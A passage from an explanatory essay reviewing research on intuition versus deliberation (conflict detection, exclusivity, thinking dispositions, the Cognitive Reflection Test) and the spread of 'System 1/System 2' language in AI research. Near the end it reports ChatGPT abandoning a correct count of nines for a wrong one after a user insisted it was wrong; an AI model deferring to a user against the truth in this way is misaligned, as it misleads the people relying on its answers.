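Even a reliable slowdown would not show that people had the right answer in mind, because they might only sense that something about the problem is odd. Conflict detection is therefore weaker evidence against exclusivity than a right answer given under a deadline and cognitive load.

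### Fast logic or a useful shortcut

In another design, experimenters reverse the usual instructions and ask people to judge whether a conclusion is believable, ignoring whether it follows. If people always processed logic slowly, it should not interfere with this quick judgement. In several studies, including one by Trippas and colleagues, logic interfered at least as much as belief interferes with judgements of logic. That seemed to be good evidence that people process logic intuitively.

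Simon Handley, who worked on those studies, now doubts this interpretation. In a commentary on De Neys's paper, Handley, Ghasemi and Białek argue that people may be responding to the wording of an argument. In the valid argument "If the shape is red, it is square. It is red. So it is square," the conclusion repeats part of a premise. An invalid version ends "So it is not square," which doesn't match the premise. But the conclusion of "If the shape is red, it is square. It is square. So it is red" also repeats part of a premise, and that argument is invalid because the shape could be a blue square.

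The researchers found the same supposed sensitivity to logic when they tested invalid arguments with matching wording. Teaching people logical principles improved their judgements of validity but did not reduce the effect of matching when they judged believability. In a later series of studies, the researchers set matching against validity, and intuitive responses mostly followed the match while deliberate ones followed logic.

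These results weaken the case against exclusivity for syllogisms and similar arguments. A fast answer can agree with logic because an experimenter happened to use arguments in which the wording and the logic favored the same answer. De Neys replies that people are unlikely to have picked up a cue that happens to match the correct answer in every field he reviewed. He thinks it more plausible that they have encountered the correct answers often enough to make them partly automatic. He agrees, however, that an intuitive answer need not share all the features of a deliberate one. In a study of moral dilemmas, for example, people were less often able to explain choices they had made intuitively.

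People are unlikely to get the bat-and-ball problem right by matching words in the question, because the answer, "5 cents", does not appear there. Someone who gives that answer in a few seconds has probably either done something closer to the required arithmetic or seen the problem before.

### The exclusivity assumption and its critics

De Neys challenges the assumption that when a tempting intuition conflicts with another answer, only deliberation can produce that other answer. The assumption doesn't cover problems like 2 + 2, which no one disputes adults can solve without deliberating. Besides the experiments, he offers a conceptual argument about what triggers deliberation. If only deliberation could produce the right answer, people would have to deliberate before they could notice that their intuition conflicted with it.

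Stanovich and his colleague Maggie Toplak replied that they had given up the exclusivity assumption by 2000. De Neys disputes the date, noting that Evans and Stanovich were still using load experiments in 2013 to argue that correct answers need Type 2 processing. He accepts that both theorists had abandoned exclusivity in print by 2019, so the two sides now largely agree on the theory. Stanovich's three-level model does not need exclusivity, but it does need some people to reach the right answer by an override. The two-response studies suggest that this is less common than the standard account of the bat-and-ball problem implies.

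In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, Dewey argues for keeping a weaker version of the assumption. She distinguishes producing an answer from selecting it. Both "10 cents" and "5 cents" might come to mind intuitively, but only deliberation reliably leads a person to select "5 cents". She recommends classifying answers as more or less likely to come from deliberation, and then checking the classification. Researchers comparing intuition with deliberation need some such method to decide which answers count as examples of each.

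The exclusivity assumption may also hold in some fields, as De Neys allows in his response to the commentaries. He is answering an objection by Low, Butterfill and Michael, who study how people work out what others believe. In experiments on this ability, three-year-olds look towards the place where a character with a mistaken belief will search, even though they name the wrong place when asked. The fast process behind these looks seems to have a fixed limit. Adults and children look in the right direction when the character is wrong about an object's location, but not when the character is wrong about its identity, though older children and adults can answer the identity question correctly when they reason about it. If this limit is real, there are some answers that this fast process cannot produce. De Neys replies that such research also shows how much people can do without deliberating.

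Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, rejects exclusivity but objects to the experiments on both sides. He argues that making one process interfere with another reveals little about how the disrupted process works on its own. He compares this to studying how people walk by shackling weights to their ankles.

Feiman's commentary also gives an example from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget showed children two equal rows of coins, then spread one row out so it looked longer. Children as old as six said the rows no longer had the same number, and Piaget concluded that they could not reason about number. Later researchers removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood far more than he had thought. Similarly, many adults get the Linda problem wrong, but people readily see that a woman called Jane is more likely to be a teacher than to be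 a teacher who walks to work.

This is a strong objection to using scores on conflict problems to measure reasoning ability. It is a weaker objection to research on overrides, because Feiman accepts that conflict problems are a good way to study interference.

Joshua Greene defends a different part of dual-process theory. He had long argued that fast intuition leads people to reject sacrificing one person to save five, and that slow deliberation leads them to accept it. He now agrees that accepting the sacrifice is not reliably slower than rejecting it. But he cites studies in which patients with one kind of brain damage accepted such sacrifices far more often than other people did, while patients with another kind rejected them far more often. Although not every study has found this contrast, it suggests two distinct processes that take about the same time. This fits Evans and Stanovich's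 claim that speed does not define the two types of processing.

Frankish proposes that deliberation consists of intuitive steps. Someone doing long division writes down the numbers, solves a small problem at a glance, writes the result, and uses it to set up the next small problem. Frankish thinks all deliberation works like this, usually with inner speech or mental images in place of paper. This process closely resembles a language model's chain of thought. De Neys finds the proposal interesting but does not see how to test it.

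### One model for both kinds of decision

Hayes and his co-authors would drop the distinction between intuition and deliberation, and a recent experiment gives them some support. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks in 60 problems. Four experts rated each stock plus or minus, and participants could see how often each expert had been right. The researchers told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect.

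In one problem, the experts had been right 87, 87, 76 and 60 percent of the time. The first gave both stocks a plus, the second gave a plus only to stock A, and the other two gave a plus only to stock B. Someone who follows the most accurate expert with a preference will choose A, while someone who counts the pluses will choose B, by three to two. If deliberating means applying explicit rules like these step by step, people who deliberate should show more signs of using them.

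The researchers compared such rules with a model called Parallel Constraint Satisfaction, which represents the experts and the stocks as a network. Each rating strengthens or weakens a stock, and the stocks in turn affect how much weight the ratings carry, until the network settles on one stock and the evidence in its favour. The model predicts that decisions will take longer when the network needs more rounds to settle, and that people will be more confident when one stock ends well ahead of the other. The researchers could therefore use response times and confidence, as well as choices, to judge which process each person was using.

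The instructions changed how long people took and how conscious their decisions felt, but not the mix of strategies they used. The network model best described most participants in both groups. Those who deliberated made better choices by a standard of rational inference, and their response times and confidence fitted the network model more closely than the intuitive group's did.

People can therefore deliberate and improve their answers without switching to a different kind of process. This supports critics who say that thinking varies along a continuum, at least for decisions of this sort. It is weaker evidence about Type 2 processing as Evans and Stanovich define it. The experiment relied on instructions, without a strict deadline or memory load, so people in the intuitive group may have deliberated too. All the evidence also stayed on the screen, and weighing it did not clearly require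 anyone to suppose something they did not believe.

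## Correlational studies: is a separate reflective level needed?

Stanovich's main evidence for the reflective mind comes from differences between people. For his model to hold, thinking dispositions must predict who reasons better among people of equal intelligence. Otherwise, capacity alone could explain Type 2 processing.

### What dispositions add to ability

To test this, researchers measure ability, dispositions and reasoning in the same people. They calculate how much of the variation in reasoning scores they can predict from ability alone, then how much more they can predict by adding disposition scores. Statisticians call this increase incremental variance.

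Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability correlates 0.5 with reasoning and a disposition correlates 0.3 with it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure predicts in another, so ability alone predicts 25 percent and the disposition alone predicts 9 percent. Together they predict less than 34 percent if they overlap. If they correlate 0.3 with each other, the share they predict jointly is

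(0.5² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.275

The disposition therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points. If it correlated 0.6 with ability, the same formula would give exactly 25 percent, so the disposition would add nothing.

Real increments can be about this small. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) cite a 2008 study by West and colleagues in which a composite measure of thinking dispositions added 3 percent after the researchers accounted for scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. They also cite a 1997 study in which Stanovich and West found that actively open-minded thinking predicted how well students evaluated arguments, beyond what their cognitive ability predicted.

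An increment of 3 percent could come partly from errors in measuring ability. Suppose true ability correlates 0.6 with reasoning, and a disposition correlates 0.5 with true ability but has no effect of its own. If the ability test correlates only 0.8 with true ability, the disposition will seem to add about 1.4 percentage points, because it is correlated with the part of true ability that the test doesn't measure. Errors in measuring dispositions have the opposite effect. Researchers usually measure dispositions with questionnaires, and people may not describe their own habits accurately, so the true contribution could be larger than 3 percent.

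### How far rationality overlaps with intelligence

Researchers have also asked how closely intelligence predicts performance on reasoning problems in general. Burgoyne and colleagues report that in 1998 Stanovich and West found a correlation of 0.53 between SAT scores and a composite of such problems. In 2016, Stanovich, West and Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a set of 20 subtests meant to measure what intelligence tests miss. Scores on it correlated 0.695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies, so the two shared about 48 percent of their variation, which is a large overlap given the assessment's purpose.

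In their own study, Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had never been to college. The participants took four reasoning tests and ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control (the ability to direct thoughts and actions towards a goal despite distractions). The researchers then estimated latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common and so remove much of the random error in each one. Rationality correlated 0.54 with general intelligence, and the reasoning tests still had something in common after general intelligence was statistically removed.

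This is good evidence that the reasoning tests measured something the ability tests did not, but it is less clear what that was. In one reasoning test, people estimated probabilities such as the chance that a patient with a positive test result has skin cancer. Those who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the correct one, so Burgoyne and colleagues left this test out of the rationality variable. The variable then depended mostly on problems like the Linda problem and was only weakly related to the Wason selection task, on which people solved an average of only 0.74 of 10 problems. They therefore interpret the variable mainly as a measure of reasoning about probability. They did not measure thinking dispositions.

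Intelligence also predicts some biases better than others. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found in seven studies that many classic biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included the error in the Linda problem and framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability were better at avoiding belief bias and at taking account of the total number of marbles in problems like the one with two trays. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that intelligence has very little to do with myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when producing or judging arguments.

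Whether intelligence helps people avoid a bias can depend on the design of the experiment. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article by Stanovich's group for the British Psychological Society, notes that several biases are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, in which each person sees only one version of a problem. One group might judge how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, while another judges how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller. Nobody sees both descriptions, so nothing prompts them to apply the rule that the second cannot be more probable than the first. Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both descriptions, and scores on these problems correlated between 0.27 and 0.40 with their three tests of fluid intelligence.

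These results support separating capacity from its use, because extra capacity seems to help less when nothing signals a need for it. They do not show that dispositions explain what capacity does not, since a bias unrelated to intelligence may also be unrelated to open-mindedness.

In a more recent study, Timothy Bates gave twins an intelligence test and a test of rationality, then compared three statistical models, one of which treated rationality as completely separate from intelligence (described in a forum post, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*). Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that rationality and intelligence were very closely tied, and that irrationality might be another way of measuring lower intelligence. That would be a serious problem for the claim that rationality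 is largely independent of intelligence, but less of one for the three-level model, which predicts that more intelligent people reason better because they can complete more overrides.

### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

The Cognitive Reflection Test may be better evidence than a questionnaire because it records what people do instead of what they say about themselves. But all its problems require arithmetic. In their commentary *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Pennycook and Ross (2016) give two possible explanations for why people's scores differ. People may differ in how well they detect and correct wrong intuitions, or they may differ mainly in numerical ability.

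The commentary responds to Sinayev and Peters (2015), whose article has the same title and favours numerical ability. They estimated reflection and numerical ability separately from people's answers to the test. Numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, including financial outcomes, and reflection added nothing. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, reached a similar conclusion by combining many earlier studies, with up to 20,307 participants in a single analysis. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 percent of the variation in reflection scores, and the researchers found no evidence of a separate reflection factor.

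The strongest reply comes from an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the Cognitive Reflection Test is just a mathematics test. With Frederick, Kahneman and another colleague, they gave 4,407 people eight problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test and eight ordinary mathematics problems of similar difficulty with no tempting wrong answer. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports how well each test predicted four other outcomes. The table shows the strength of each prediction when the researchers held the other test constant.

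| Outcome | Mathematics test | Cognitive Reflection Test |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs, such as accepting evolution and rejecting the paranormal | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Preferences about delay and risk | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer but little or no mathematics | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The reflection test predicted every outcome except numeracy better than the mathematics test did. To rule out the measurement problem described earlier, the researchers also estimated how well a perfectly reliable mathematics test would have predicted the outcomes. Even with this correction, the reflection test improved predictions of the last three.

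These findings are compatible with a large overlap between the two tests. Meyer and colleagues estimate that the tests would correlate at 0.88 if both were perfectly reliable, but the reflection test could still measure something useful in the part they do not share. However, the researchers compared it with a test of mathematics, not of general intelligence, so some of what it added might come from other intellectual abilities, which Otero and colleagues took into account.

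Meyer and colleagues then told people which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. This removes the need to notice an error but leaves the mathematics unchanged. The new scores predicted numeracy and performance on the mathematics test better than the original scores did, but predicted preferences and success on the non-mathematical problems less well. Both sets of scores predicted beliefs about equally well. This pattern is hard to explain if the original test measured only mathematical ability. The more natural explanation is that people differ in how often they notice an error without help.

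The second chance also shows that failing to notice errors explains only some of them. After people learned which answers were wrong, their average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so they corrected only about 23 percent of their errors. Some may not have tried very hard, but many probably could not solve the problems. *Slower is not always better* disputes a claim by Toplak and her colleagues that the Cognitive Reflection Test "certainly does not" owe its predictive power to gaps in people's knowledge.

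### From a statistical factor to a level of control

If future studies confirm a separate reflection factor, they will show that people differ in some way that intelligence tests do not fully measure, but not that a separate level of the mind produces the difference. Knowledge of probability could make scores on several reasoning tests correlate without controlling when anyone deliberates. Burgoyne and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that their reasoning tests may have correlated partly because they had similar formats. Conversely, if everyone had the same rule for starting an override, that rule would control their thinking, but a correlational study would not detect it because people would not differ in it.

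Woods's objection that Stanovich assigns functions to levels by what intelligence tests measure is therefore important. These tests leave out many functions, which need not all belong to the same level. Woods also notes that Stanovich's algorithmic mind includes both the knowledge used to calculate answers and the ability to suppress a response, which seem to be quite different functions. Stanovich also cannot draw a sharp line between dispositions and knowledge, because someone who correctly follows a decision-making procedure will gather information and consider the consequences, and so will look like someone with good thinking dispositions.

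Evans and Stanovich use measures of thinking dispositions to place people on a continuum within Type 2 processing. Evidence that dispositions matter can therefore support a distinction within Type 2 processing, but it does not establish a third type.

The correlation between intelligence and reasoning also has more than one possible explanation. Intelligent people may be better at sustaining an override, but they may also have better intuitions. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Thompson and colleagues in which people who scored higher on an intelligence test gave correct intuitive answers more often. If this is common, part of the correlation comes from Type 1 processing.

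### The switch problem

If a reflective level does start overrides, something has to trigger it when an override is needed. De Neys calls this the switch problem in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*. The switch is easy to explain when a person has no intuition about a problem and so has to deliberate, or when other people point out a mistake. For example, someone who assumes that a new colleague called Sue is a woman will stop and think if told that Sue is a man. The switch is harder to explain when a person works on the bat-and-ball problem alone, because they get no such feedback.

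A common proposal is that deliberation monitors intuition and intervenes when the two conflict. De Neys points out that people would then have to be deliberating already to detect the conflict. A less demanding check would either be able to produce the deliberate answer, in which case that answer doesn't need much effort after all, or have nothing to compare with the intuition. De Neys also rejects a third system that compares the two answers automatically, because it would have to wait for deliberation to produce one of them. A reflective mind that worked by comparing answers would have the same problem.

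Other theorists avoid the need for a switch by proposing that both kinds of processing run all the time. But people would then waste effort on easy problems, and if they always waited for the slow answer, they would lose the advantage of the fast one. Another option is to suppose that people switch only when something outside them makes them do so or when they have no intuition at all. De Neys considers this coherent, but it does not explain how anyone corrects a wrong intuition unaided.

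His argument against low-effort checks is less convincing for the bat-and-ball problem, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A person can discover that 10 cents is wrong without knowing the right answer. Something still has to start the check, but it could be a general habit of checking that does not depend on detecting a conflict first. Stanovich assigns this kind of disposition to the reflective mind.

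### Uncertainty between intuitions

De Neys's own solution has two parts. The decision to deliberate is itself intuitive, and intuition can produce both the tempting answer and its rival. The second part requires giving up the exclusivity assumption. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends largely on how well practice has made the response automatic. The uncertainty, U, depends on the difference between the two strengths, I₁ and I₂:

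U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A person starts to deliberate when U rises above a threshold. De Neys compares this to choosing a dessert. Someone who loves ice cream and dislikes cupcakes chooses at once, but someone who likes both equally has to think about it.

The table applies the model to the bat-and-ball problem, with invented strengths and a threshold of 0.7.

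| Situation | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has had little practice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Answers 10 cents without deliberating |
| The person has had more practice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Starts to deliberate |
| Deliberation suppresses "10 cents" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Stops and answers 5 cents |
| Deliberation finds an argument for "10 cents" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Stops and answers 10 cents |

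In the last two rows, deliberation changes the strengths of the intuitions, and this feedback determines when deliberation stops. It can stop at a wrong answer because stopping depends on how strong the intuitions are, not on whether they are correct. Deliberation can also prolong itself. If the person looks for an argument for "10 cents" and fails to find one, that intuition may weaken until it is closer in strength to "5 cents", which increases the uncertainty.

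The model explains how someone can sense a conflict and still answer wrongly without deliberating, since a weak competing intuition may not raise the uncertainty above the threshold. It also avoids the regress, because people do not have to deliberate about whether to deliberate. But De Neys presents it as a preliminary, verbal model, and the formula is probably too simple. Two weak intuitions with strengths of 0.1 produce the same maximum uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would give 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But a person with no intuition, or only one, would then have an uncertainty of zero and never start to deliberate.

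To test the model, researchers need to measure each intuition's strength independently of whether the person went on to deliberate. Otherwise they could explain any result afterwards by assuming suitable strengths. There is little direct evidence so far that correct intuitions come from practice, though De Neys considers some recent training studies promising.

### The feeling of rightness

Thompson had already proposed that people tend to deliberate when an intuitive answer comes with only a weak feeling of rightness, meaning their immediate sense of how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, Newman and Thompson (2023) object that De Neys neglected the large literature on how people monitor their own thinking. They point in particular to a 2017 framework by Thompson and Rakefet Ackerman, which covers what starts and ends deliberation. De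 Neys does mention this framework in his article, and says that the feeling of rightness plays essentially the same role as uncertainty in his model.

The two accounts are most alike when a person has only one intuition. In De Neys's model, uncertainty (U) is then 1 minus the strength of that intuition, so a weak intuition leads to deliberation much as a weak feeling of rightness does. Neither signal requires the person to have any idea of the right answer. The feeling of rightness could therefore start deliberation even if the exclusivity assumption were true, though it would not reliably identify errors.

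People who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem tend to think the problem is easy, so their feeling of rightness is probably strong just when they most need to doubt their answer. In 2013, Thompson and colleagues investigated whether how easily an answer comes to mind is one of the cues that determine whether people think further. If it is, a problem with a tempting wrong answer will often lead people to give that answer and to feel too sure of it to check.

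### What remains for a reflective level

Even if deliberation starts automatically, a reflective mind could still affect how easily it starts. Suppose two people each have two intuitions, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, so that their uncertainty is 0.7. If one person's threshold is 0.6 and the other's is 0.8, only the first will deliberate, even if they are equally intelligent. De Neys suggests that the threshold may vary between tasks. If it also varied between people, this could explain why some are more reflective than others.

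People may also differ in how much evidence they want before they settle on an answer. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Jackson and colleagues that measured this as a "control threshold". People did better on reasoning tests if they had higher control thresholds, higher fluid intelligence, and a tendency to give less weight to evidence as it accumulated. These three factors fully accounted for the correlations among the reasoning tests. This result supports a reflective level more directly than a small improvement in prediction from a questionnaire does, because it concerns how people decide when to stop thinking. The result does not show where the thresholds come from, or whether people can deliberately change them.

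A person's goals also affect how long it is worth thinking. De Neys notes that people may abandon a hard problem when another task is more urgent or rewarding. His formula gives the same uncertainty for a puzzle as for a choice between two mortgages if the intuitions are equally strong. To explain why someone would think longer about the mortgage, the model must include what that person wants and the consequences of a mistake.

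## How System 1 and System 2 entered AI research

AI researchers mostly borrowed the two-part version of dual-process theory and left out Stanovich's reflective mind. They never agreed on what System 2 should mean in a computer, and have used the term for searching through possible moves, applying logical rules, representing causes and reusable concepts, and writing out long chains of reasoning. Some writers used it to set a research agenda, some to offer an explanation, and others to describe a product.

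### From psychology to popular usage

Many AI researchers learned Stanovich's 1999 labels from Kahneman's 2011 book. In *On logic and generative AI*, Gurevich and Blass (2024) take their description of System 1 from the book and credit Kahneman and Amos Tversky with discovering that two distinct systems drive human thinking. Their account omits Stanovich and his reasons for later replacing "System" with "Type".

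By about 2011, members of online rationality forums were discussing the same research, mainly to improve their own judgement, and they still used the terms System 1 and System 2 to describe people. Some borrowed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's image of the conscious mind as a rider on an elephant and asked how the rider might train the elephant.

AI already had a similar division. *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Bonnefon and Rahwan, December 2020) traced it to the time before machine learning became dominant, when some programs relied on quick rules of thumb and others on carefully written rules and formal logic. The two approaches often overlapped, because a logic program would take too long to check every possibility, so programmers used rules of thumb to narrow the options.

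### Search as System 2

A program can choose a move in a board game by running a neural network once on the current position, or by tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and compares the outcomes. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber likened the network to System 1 and the search to System 2. Their program played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The search usually ran 10,000 simulations per move, while the network did not look ahead.

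Anthony and his co-authors used the analogy to explain their training method, in which the network learned from the search and then guided later searches. They compared this to a player whose intuition suggests promising moves and improves with repeated study. System 2 in this sense needs a way to work out exactly what each move would lead to, which the rules of Hex provide but most everyday decisions lack. It does not need language or consciousness.

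### Bengio's agenda for deep learning

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), used the terms as a slogan for future research. In his lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Bengio (2019) labelled current deep learning System 1 and future deep learning System 2. He asked whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough to reach human-level AI. He noted that existing systems needed too many examples, depended on people to label data, and made stupid errors.

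Bengio was most concerned with what happens when conditions change. A neural network usually does well on new examples that resemble its training data, but people can also cope with situations unlike any they have met. He gave the example of someone who escapes from a car by breaking the window with a headrest. That person may never have seen this done, but can combine what they know about headrests and glass. Researchers call this ability systematic generalization, and Bengio judged that deep learning was "not very successful" at it.

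Part of his proposed solution was to have networks learn causes. He assumed that a change in the world usually starts with a few causes and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. If so, a model that represents causes separately has little to relearn.

Suppose A causes B and each has ten possible values. Something then changes how often each value of A occurs, but not how A affects B. One model stores the probabilities of A, and the probabilities of B for each value of A. It has to relearn only nine numbers, because the tenth probability of A follows from the other nine. Another model stores the same information in reverse, as the probabilities of B, and of A for each value of B. It may have to relearn all of these, which takes 9 + (10 × 9) = 99 numbers. The first model should therefore adapt after fewer observations. Bengio proposed using this difference in speed to discover which of two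 variables is the cause.

He also wanted networks to work with a few concepts at a time. In his "consciousness prior", a network has a large unconscious state, and attention selects a handful of its elements to form a small conscious state. A handful might be enough, since a statement like "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is a reliable prediction that uses very little information. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) develops the idea and proposes that people can generally put the concepts they manipulate consciously into words. Knowledge that they cannot put into words would stay in System 1.

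Bengio contrasted this programme with classical AI, in which programmers wrote rules for manipulating symbols. He wanted to build System 2 by extending deep learning. It would have some of what symbols offer, such as variables and small pieces of knowledge that a system can recombine, but networks would learn these from data, connect them to perception, and handle uncertainty.

Most of these ideas were hypotheses to test. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, summarises a later talk by Bengio. In it, he still compared existing AI systems to System 1 and presented a new kind of network as a possible way to add System 2.

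### Logic as System 2

Other researchers used the same two terms to argue that neural networks would need help from symbolic AI. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) drew "a very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and methods that use logic, search, planning and explicit knowledge. Systems that combine machine learning with such methods are called neuro-symbolic.

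They considered machine learning an incomplete System 1 because it still lacked common sense and a basic grasp of causality, which they counted as part of human intuition. They also did not assume that a machine's System 2 should copy the human one. People can deliberate about only one complex problem at a time, but a computer could run several lines of reasoning at once, so the paper asks whether this human limit is "a bug or a feature".

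Booch and colleagues wrote their paper as a research agenda that includes several questions about control. They ask what should make a machine switch from System 1 to System 2, and suggest that it switch when System 1 finds no solution, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone will need an explanation. They also ask when System 2 should return a problem to System 1. They argue that a machine needs some knowledge of its own abilities and of what is at stake to make these choices. Stanovich assigns a similar role to the reflective mind, although Booch and colleagues draw mainly on Kahneman. Some of the same researchers later built a system, described in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, with a separate component that chooses between fast and slow solvers.

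Kahneman took part in these discussions. *Panels and Podcasts*, a list of public events, includes a 2020 panel on thinking fast and slow in AI where he appeared with Bengio and two other pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. That December he spoke at an online debate. The programme, *AI DEBATE 2* (2020), lists his remarks as "System 1 is not non-symbolic", a title that contradicts a mapping in which System 1 is neural and only System 2 uses symbols. Another speaker, the computer scientist Luis Lamb, defended combining machine learning with logical reasoning as consistent with Kahneman's two systems.

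Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed this confusion as it stood in 2020. Developers mostly agreed that machine learning was the fast kind of thinking, but they agreed less about the slow kind. Some wanted a symbolic model and others a modified form of machine learning. Even the claim about machine learning was unclear, because developers often failed to distinguish training a network from using it, and counted both as fast thinking although training can be very slow. Bonnefon and Rahwan concluded that machines do not think fast and slow as people do, but that a "folk theory" of fast and slow thinking influences the people who build and use them. *Thinking Fast And Slow In Human-Centered AI* is harsher and calls many uses of the idea a "token reference".

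The neuro-symbolic reading persisted after ChatGPT's release. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, treat language models as System 1 and symbolic programs as System 2. They cite Bengio's lecture for this mapping, but Bengio rejects rule-based symbol manipulation in his slides. To show the need for symbols, they describe a conversation from November 2023 in which ChatGPT correctly said that the digit 9 appears 20 times in the numbers from 1 to 100, then changed its answer to 19 when they told it that it was wrong. This is weak evidence for their view, because ChatGPT had a symbolic mathematics tool available and had found the right answer before it deferred to the user.

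Gronchi and Perini's more useful contribution is to match theories in psychology with ways of connecting neural and symbolic programs. A default-interventionist theory corresponds to running one after the other, and a theory of parallel processes corresponds to running both and combining the results. De Neys's work on logical intuition is harder to fit into this scheme. Its counterpart is a neural network that solves mathematics or chess problems by itself, and they ask whether such a network would need a symbolic component at all, the same question that the exclusivity assumption raises about people.

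### From two programs to one model that writes

In 2021, Nye and colleagues built a story-writing system that followed the neuro-symbolic pattern, with GPT-3 as System 1 and a separate program to check its sentences. Chain-of-thought prompting became widely known in 2022 and made the separate program seem less necessary. That same year, Hagendorff and colleagues compared the reasoning steps that models wrote out to System 2.

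In November 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, brought the comparison to a much larger audience in an online introduction to language models. He described the models of the time as having only a System 1, since they produced each word at about the same rate however hard the question was. He hoped for a model that a user could leave to think for half an hour to get a more accurate answer. He used System 2 to mean this ability to turn time into accuracy, and did not mention logic or causality in describing the goal.

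In the same month Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, researchers at Meta, proposed System 2 Attention, a technique for dealing with irrelevant or misleading material in a prompt. Suppose a user asks where a politician was born and adds, "I think it was Chicago, but I'm not sure." The mention of Chicago can make a model more likely to give that answer, even if it is wrong. With System 2 Attention, the model first rewrites the prompt to keep only the relevant parts, then answers the rewritten version, which no longer mentions Chicago. Weston and Sukhbaatar reported more accurate and objective answers, and less tendency to agree with the user.

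"Attention" here means both concentrating on something and the operation by which a language model's layers combine information from different parts of the text. Weston and Sukhbaatar blamed that operation for letting irrelevant material affect the answer, and used deliberate rewriting to correct the problem. Bengio had been more hopeful about it. The abstract NeurIPS published for his lecture lists "soft-attention", the form that language models use, among the tools opening the way to System 2.

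OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and described it as a model that spends more time thinking before it responds. ChatGPT showed users how long o1 had "thought" about a question, so the language of slow thinking became part of the product. Bonnefon and Rahwan had warned four years earlier that designers could use such signals to influence people's trust. They also cited evidence that people trust a prediction more if a person took a long time over it, but less if a machine did.

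By 2025 researchers were saying that language models had moved, or were moving, from System 1 to System 2. Li and colleagues organised their survey of reasoning models around this shift. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) cites that survey, along with Weston and Sukhbaatar, for the claim that language models are moving from intuitive System 1 processing towards deliberate System 2 reasoning. The idea was by then familiar enough to serve as background for the paper's quite different experiments, which add strings of meaningless characters, such as spaces and full stops, to a prompt.

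Trappenberg's *Position paper*, written after the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek's R1 appeared, still compares language models to System 1. He thinks the reasons they give are most likely memorised associations, adjusted by training with rewards. For System 2 he proposes causal models, which represent what would happen if someone intervened. He imagines a case in which anxiety causes both smoking and cancer. Smokers would then get cancer more often, so a system that learned only associations could use smoking to predict cancer. A causal model could also work out that giving up smoking would not lower the risk of cancer.

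### When language models became System 2

Roitman's 2026 handbook reverses the usual classification by counting language models as System 2 because they write token by token. Karpathy had cited the same fact as a reason to call them System 1. They differ because Karpathy compared language models with a future system that could think for longer, while Roitman compares them with small programs that return a decision in a few hundredths of a second.

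His purpose is to help engineers choose between products, and one of the models he covers has the name System One Gemma. He supports his advice with a calculation. Suppose an engineer wants the probability that an email is spam and estimates it by asking a language model the same yes-or-no question many times. If the model says yes with probability *p*, the number of answers needed to estimate *p* within a margin ε, with 95 percent confidence, is about

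N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ ε²

In the worst case, when *p* is 0.5, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 97 answers, and a margin of 1 point requires 9,604. A program designed for the task returns a probability after one run.

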